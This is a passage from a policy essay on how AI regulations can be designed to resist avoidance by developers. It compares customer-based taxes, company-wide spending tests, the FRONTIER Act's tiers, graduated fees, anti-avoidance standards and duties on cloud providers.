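Companies can't avoid a rule by restructuring if it depends on a fact they don't control, such as the national unemployment rate in H.R. 10044. But a rule tied to that rate treats every company alike. To reach particular developers or employers, lawmakers have to use facts about those companies, and some of those facts are cheaper to change than others. When lawmakers make a rule harder to avoid, the public bears less risk, and the company's owners or customers pay for compliance.

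### Following the customer

Value-added tax depends on where the customer is. A company in Dublin that sells a subscription to a household in Paris charges French tax, so moving its office wouldn't change the tax. In *Cash-Flow Taxes in an International Setting* (2018), the economists Alan Auerbach and Michael Devereux examine a similar tax on profits. A country would tax a company's sales to local customers, minus what the company spent on local staff and supplies.

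Suppose the UK charged such a tax at 20%, and a developer sold £100 million of AI services there and spent £40 million on British staff and data centres. It would deduct the £40 million and owe 20% of the remaining £60 million, or £12 million, wherever it kept its headquarters and patents. If it moved the staff and data centres abroad, it would lose the deduction and owe £20 million. Economists expect a stronger pound or higher British wages to cancel the advantage of the deduction over time, leaving companies no tax reason to prefer one location over another.

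A tax like this on every industry is equivalent to a value-added tax combined with an equal cut in taxes on wages, so its burden falls mainly on people who live off profits and existing wealth rather than wages. A charge on AI alone would work more like a digital services tax, much of which Amazon and Google passed on to their customers.

American sales tax shows how basing a rule on where customers are can stop firms from avoiding it by relocating. For years, a state could make a seller collect its tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, which let Amazon avoid collecting it in many states. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court let states base the duty on sales to local customers instead, so sellers could no longer avoid it by moving a warehouse across a state line.

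Rules based on where customers are located still leave gaps. A bank with offices in Paris and Geneva could buy all its AI accounts through Geneva, so a tax on French customers would miss the staff using them in Paris. The government could instead tax accounts where they are used, but then the developer would have to find out where that is. A developer can also avoid the rule by withholding its product from the country. A company that uses a powerful model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets, has no customers for it and so escapes the rule, even if the model could do great harm.

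### The company instead of the model

Whether an entity-based rule applies depends on features of the whole company, so the rule can cover internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Ball is the policy writer who predicted that compute thresholds would fail, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

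Splitting a training run into stages, distilling a model, or using more computing power on each answer does not help a company escape a test based on its research budget, because the budget counts in every case. Regulators also would not have to settle what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy should count twice, and whether a new model should inherit the compute of an older model that helped design it. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

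Regulators would also have less need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, however it names those models. The duties could also cover risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

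They also consider rules triggered directly by a dangerous property, such as a model's tendency to deceive. They reject this for now, partly because a company could avoid duties by not testing for the property. A trigger based on spending doesn't discourage testing in the same way.

A company could still try to relabel its spending. A developer with a budget of $1.05 billion might reclassify $60 million of research as product engineering. China gave companies a reason to do the reverse when it cut the profit tax of those whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and their co-authors found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that part of the resulting rise in reported research was other spending that companies had relabelled.

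A company could also divide its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American courts and regulators already know how to handle this. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company that is separate only on paper. Bankruptcy judges can pool the debts of related companies, and labour and banking regulators have tests for whether several companies are really one. With perhaps five to ten American companies at the frontier, an artificial split would be easy to notice.

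### Three tests, four companies

The federal FRONTIER Act combines a model test with company-wide tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has basic duties. A company also counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

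Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each tier adds to the duties of the one below it. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones must have a licensed outside body assess their safeguards continuously.

The table compares the $1 billion tier with the heavier state duties and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test, using four hypothetical companies whose figures are the same every year.

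| Company | Heavier state duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's test | FRONTIER Act, large tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software group: $800 million of revenue, $150 million spent on AI, one model above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| New laboratory: no revenue, $1.2 billion spent on AI, one model above 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Large developer: $5 billion of revenue, $3 billion spent on AI, every model just under 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
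| Mid-sized developer: $200 million of revenue, $500 million spent on AI, one model above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold removes most of the software group's reason to trim a training run to just under 10^26 FLOP, because crossing 10^26 FLOP brings only the lighter duties. But a developer that keeps every model below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the Act, however much it spends.

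The 36-month window moves forward every month, so delaying a transaction helps a company much less than it does under the state laws' calendar-year test. A developer that spends $30 million a month reaches $1.02 billion after 34 months. If it delays $25 million of the last month's spending, it gains one month. The window also keeps a company covered for some time after it cuts back, so the owners of a shrinking AI business would keep paying for audits.

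Two details of the July text could cause problems. Its spending total includes security and evaluation, so a company at $990 million would reach the threshold by spending $10 million more on safety tests. It also defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might not accept such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt with a one-word amendment.

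The owners of covered companies would bear most of the cost, because it is largely fixed. A compliance programme costing $14 million a year adds at most 1.4% to the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year. It adds 4.2% to the budget of a company that reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold by spending $333 million a year.

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The software group in the table could have lost its heavier state duties, and the public would then have gone without the group's safety framework. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version does not override stronger state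 laws.

### "And", "or", and a regulator who can add names

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws join their tests with "and", so a company can escape the heavier duties by staying under just one line, whichever is cheapest. Suppose the duties cost a company $14 million a year, staying under the compute line would cost it $5 million, and staying under a spending line would cost $30 million. The company would spend the $5 million to escape. If the tests were joined with "or", it would have to stay under both lines, which would cost $35 million, so it would comply. H.R. 10044 similarly taxes whichever of two bases brings in more.

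A rule that joins two thresholds with "or" works only if each threshold measures AI activity. A rule covering companies that reach either 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue would include supermarkets. A rule set at 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion a year in AI research spending would cover all four companies in the table, including the software group, which may have trained its one large model as an experiment.

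Lawmakers can instead let a regulator bring a company or model under the rules even if it falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can. This makes it risky to stop a training run just short of the threshold. It is also the only one of these designs that can respond to techniques legislators did not foresee. The expert group that advised California favours some flexibility of this kind. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommends ways to update the numbers and to replace the measure if it stops working.

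American financial regulators tried designation in 2013 and 2014, when the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel created after the financial crisis, designated four large non-bank companies for stricter supervision. This led General Electric to sell most of its finance business, which may have been good for the public, and the council withdrew that designation in 2016. The insurer MetLife persuaded a judge to overturn its designation the same year, and by the end of 2018 none of the four remained. The designations lasted only a few years, even though the council had chosen obvious targets.

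The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and predicts that the office will be underpowered. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will become more capable, but only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover their developers. Even the emergency power to suspend a model would apply only to companies that had crossed the compute threshold. Smaller developers and their investors would benefit from knowing that the regulator could not extend the duties to them.

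The value of that assurance depends on how burdensome the duties are. If a small developer has a 5% chance of designation and the duties cost $14 million a year, its expected cost is $700,000 a year. That would trouble a start-up of seven people but not a laboratory with $500 million. Investors would have much more reason to worry if designation meant waiting for approval before each release, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require for advanced models.

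### Duties that grow gradually

In the earlier example, where the heavier duties cost $14 million a year, a developer expecting $520 million of revenue gained by staying below the $500 million line. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by making the cost rise gradually above the line. Suppose a developer paid a fee of 2% of its revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $14 million, and the regulator used the money to run the audits itself. A developer with $520 million would owe $400,000. It would never gain by turning away a customer, because each extra dollar of revenue would add 40 cents to its profit before the fee and at most 2 cents to the fee.

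Under the slope, a developer above $500 million of revenue would owe more with each sale until the fee reached its maximum at $1.2 billion. Over that range the fee would work like a revenue tax, and customers would bear part of it. Under the notch, the $14 million is a fixed cost that comes out of profit.

Some duties are hard to scale to a company's size. A company can't write 3% of a safety framework, though a law could require an audit every three years from smaller companies and every year from larger ones. Each step is still a small notch, a threshold where a company's duties jump. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers work this way, with jumps at $1 billion and $10 billion of spending.

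A gradual rule can also reward the wrong thing. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier classes of car. Ito and Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) found that carmakers added weight, and that models clustered just above the weights where the target became easier. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage in a crash, so other road users bore part of the burden. A smooth schedule would have removed the clusters, but every extra kilogram would still have earned a slightly easier target.

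AI rules can create the same problem whenever they adjust a target for a feature the company chooses. Suppose a rule allowed hiring tools a higher error rate for specialised jobs, because those are harder to judge. Vendors would describe ordinary jobs as specialised, and applicants for those jobs would face more errors. Total revenue is a safer basis for a sliding scale, because a company has little reason to reduce its revenue.

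### A general standard against avoidance

Lawmakers could also write a broad standard that disregards any arrangement made mainly to escape the rule. American tax law, for example, disregards a transaction unless it both changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Under a similar standard for AI, a developer that stopped training at 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP and paid a partner extra to finish the model would have to show a commercial reason for the arrangement.

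The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains when a precise rule is worth its cost. A precise rule costs more to write, because lawmakers must work out the details in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because every company has to pay for advice about what it means and a court may have to decide each case. Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per company to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $50,000 per company to apply. The precise rule then costs less in total if it covers at least 184 companies.

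| Companies covered | Total cost of a precise rule | Total cost of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.01 million | $1.5 million |
| 184 | $10.18 million | $10.2 million |
| 50,000 | $60 million | $2.5 billion |

With these invented figures, the standard is cheaper for fewer than about 184 companies. It would therefore suit frontier developers, who are few and change their methods often, much better than the thousands of employers that use hiring tools.

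David Weisbach, a tax scholar, argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that an anti-avoidance standard can also simplify the rest of the law. Legislators can write plain rules for ordinary cases and leave unusual ones to the standard, instead of adding a clause for every way of avoiding the law. New York's clause on people "acting in concert" comes close to such a standard.

A standard fails when a company has a real commercial reason to restructure, even if doing so also lets it escape a duty. For example, it might distil a model to make it cheaper to run. Courts could catch a company that sold its laboratory to a friend for a dollar, but probably not one that sold it to staff who would have bought it anyway.

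Legal uncertainty burdens companies that were never trying to avoid the rules. Suppose a start-up licenses its models to a large partner, and its lawyers see a 10% chance that a court would treat the two as one developer. If complying with the resulting duties would cost $14 million, the start-up might pay for a legal opinion, accept a less useful deal or give up the partner. A large developer can afford the legal advice. Customers might also prefer the large developer, as websites preferred large vendors after the GDPR.

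### A duty on the cloud provider

Who must comply affects how much avoidance there is, even where it doesn't affect who bears the burden, because some parties can avoid a rule more easily than others. A company that owns a large data centre, for example, can't move it and has to know who is renting it to bill them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for AI. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use other private companies in this way, such as airlines that check passengers' identities and banks that look for money laundering.

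According to Heim and colleagues, providers could probably tell whether a job is training a large model or answering queries, and how much computing power it uses. They already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Without access to a customer's code, they can't tell what data the customer trains on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A duty on providers could therefore help enforce a compute threshold, but would do little to enforce a rule on how an employer uses a hiring tool.

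The duty would expose some split training. If two companies train one model in turn on the same provider's machines, the provider's records would show both runs, though it might not know that the second continued the first. If they use different providers, nobody sees both runs unless the providers share records or report to the government.

A developer that owns its data centres could avoid a duty that applied only to rentals, so Heim and colleagues want to cover internal computing too, though the developer would then be checking itself. A provider that rents to outsiders also has a conflict of interest, because the customers it polices pay it. Chip sellers can find it hard to know where a customer's hardware ends up. According to Hashim and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at congressional hearings in December 2026 that he had been unaware of chips reaching China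 through Megaspeed, a company Nvidia supplied.

If every provider had to check its customers' identity and ownership, customers would probably pay most of the cost, because they could not avoid it by switching providers. Suppose each customer's check costs $5,000 a year. That is 0.01% of the bill for a developer renting $50 million of computing power, but 10% for a university group renting $50,000. Heim and colleagues would limit the duty to customers running very large jobs, so they expect little effect on competition. But a customer could then divide one large job among ten shell companies, each too small to be checked. A lower limit would catch more of these shell companies but also raise costs for more small customers.

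Customers could also move to a provider in a country without the duty. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it together, and warn that American providers might otherwise lose business abroad, including from foreign governments. Chinese developers' use of data centres in Southeast Asia supports this concern, though the chip ban they face is a much stronger reason to move than a request for identification.

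### Catching harmless firms or protecting nobody

Most ways of making a rule harder to escape also make it broader. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, as a rule that goes too far. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's software chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted, but a mid-sized employer would have faced the same problem.

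They also worry that fewer people will try new uses of AI if each one needs approval from senior managers and lawyers. Much of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from many people trying it in many ways. Customers and staff would miss out on the improvements this produces, and nobody could identify who had lost.

The opposite objection is that a rule with a high threshold leaves out companies that can cause the same harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their own proposal could have this problem. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, covering only the largest companies would not be enough. They reply that the largest companies would still create risks that no others do. For the other companies, they suggest a separate company-based rule if few are involved, and heavy spending on stronger defences if many are. They doubt that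 governments could control who possesses powerful models without threatening personal liberty.

The choice between a broad and a narrow rule depends on how many harmless companies the broad one covers and how much harm the narrow one fails to prevent. Suppose 10 companies in a group of 1,000 are dangerous, and compliance costs $1 million each and prevents the harm. A broad rule covering all 1,000 costs $1 billion, and a narrow rule covering only five of the dangerous ones costs $5 million. The broad rule costs $995 million more and stops five more dangerous companies, so it is worth having only if those five would otherwise do more than $199 million of harm each, on average. A tool that wrongly rejects some job applicants may do less harm than that, while a model that helps someone start an epidemic would do many times more. This favours broad coverage for catastrophic risks, if each company's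 duties are cheap, and narrower triggers for most rules on everyday use.

The table covers five responses to each design. "E" marks an entry based mainly on evidence, nearly all from outside AI, and "R" marks one based on reasoning.

| Design | Price rises | Split training | Split companies | Relabelling | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the customer | Likely if the cost grows with sales (E) | Open (R) | Open unless affiliates count (R) | Open (R) | Blocked, unless the company withdraws the product (E) |
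| Test the whole company | Small, since most costs are fixed (R) | Blocked by a pure spending test, open if a model test must also be met (R) | Mostly blocked if affiliates count (R) | Open, because companies can reclassify spending (E) | Open unless the rule also follows the customer (R) |
| Join triggers with "or", or allow designation | Small (R) | Mostly blocked (R) | Open to a company that really shrinks (E) | Partly blocked (R) | Open unless the rule also follows the customer (R) |
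| Raise duties gradually | Likely over the range where duties rise with sales (E) | Less tempting near the line (R) | Less tempting near the line (R) | Open if the target depends on a feature the company chooses (E) | Little effect (R) |
| Add an anti-avoidance standard | Little effect (R) | Blocked if there is no commercial reason (R) | Blocked if there is no commercial reason (R) | Blocked when the label is plainly false (R) | Open to a company that really moves (R) |
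| Put a duty on cloud providers | Likely, but small for large customers (R) | Visible if providers share records (R) | Partly blocked by identity checks (R) | Blocked for the amount of compute, open for the use of AI (R) | Open unless other countries join (E) |
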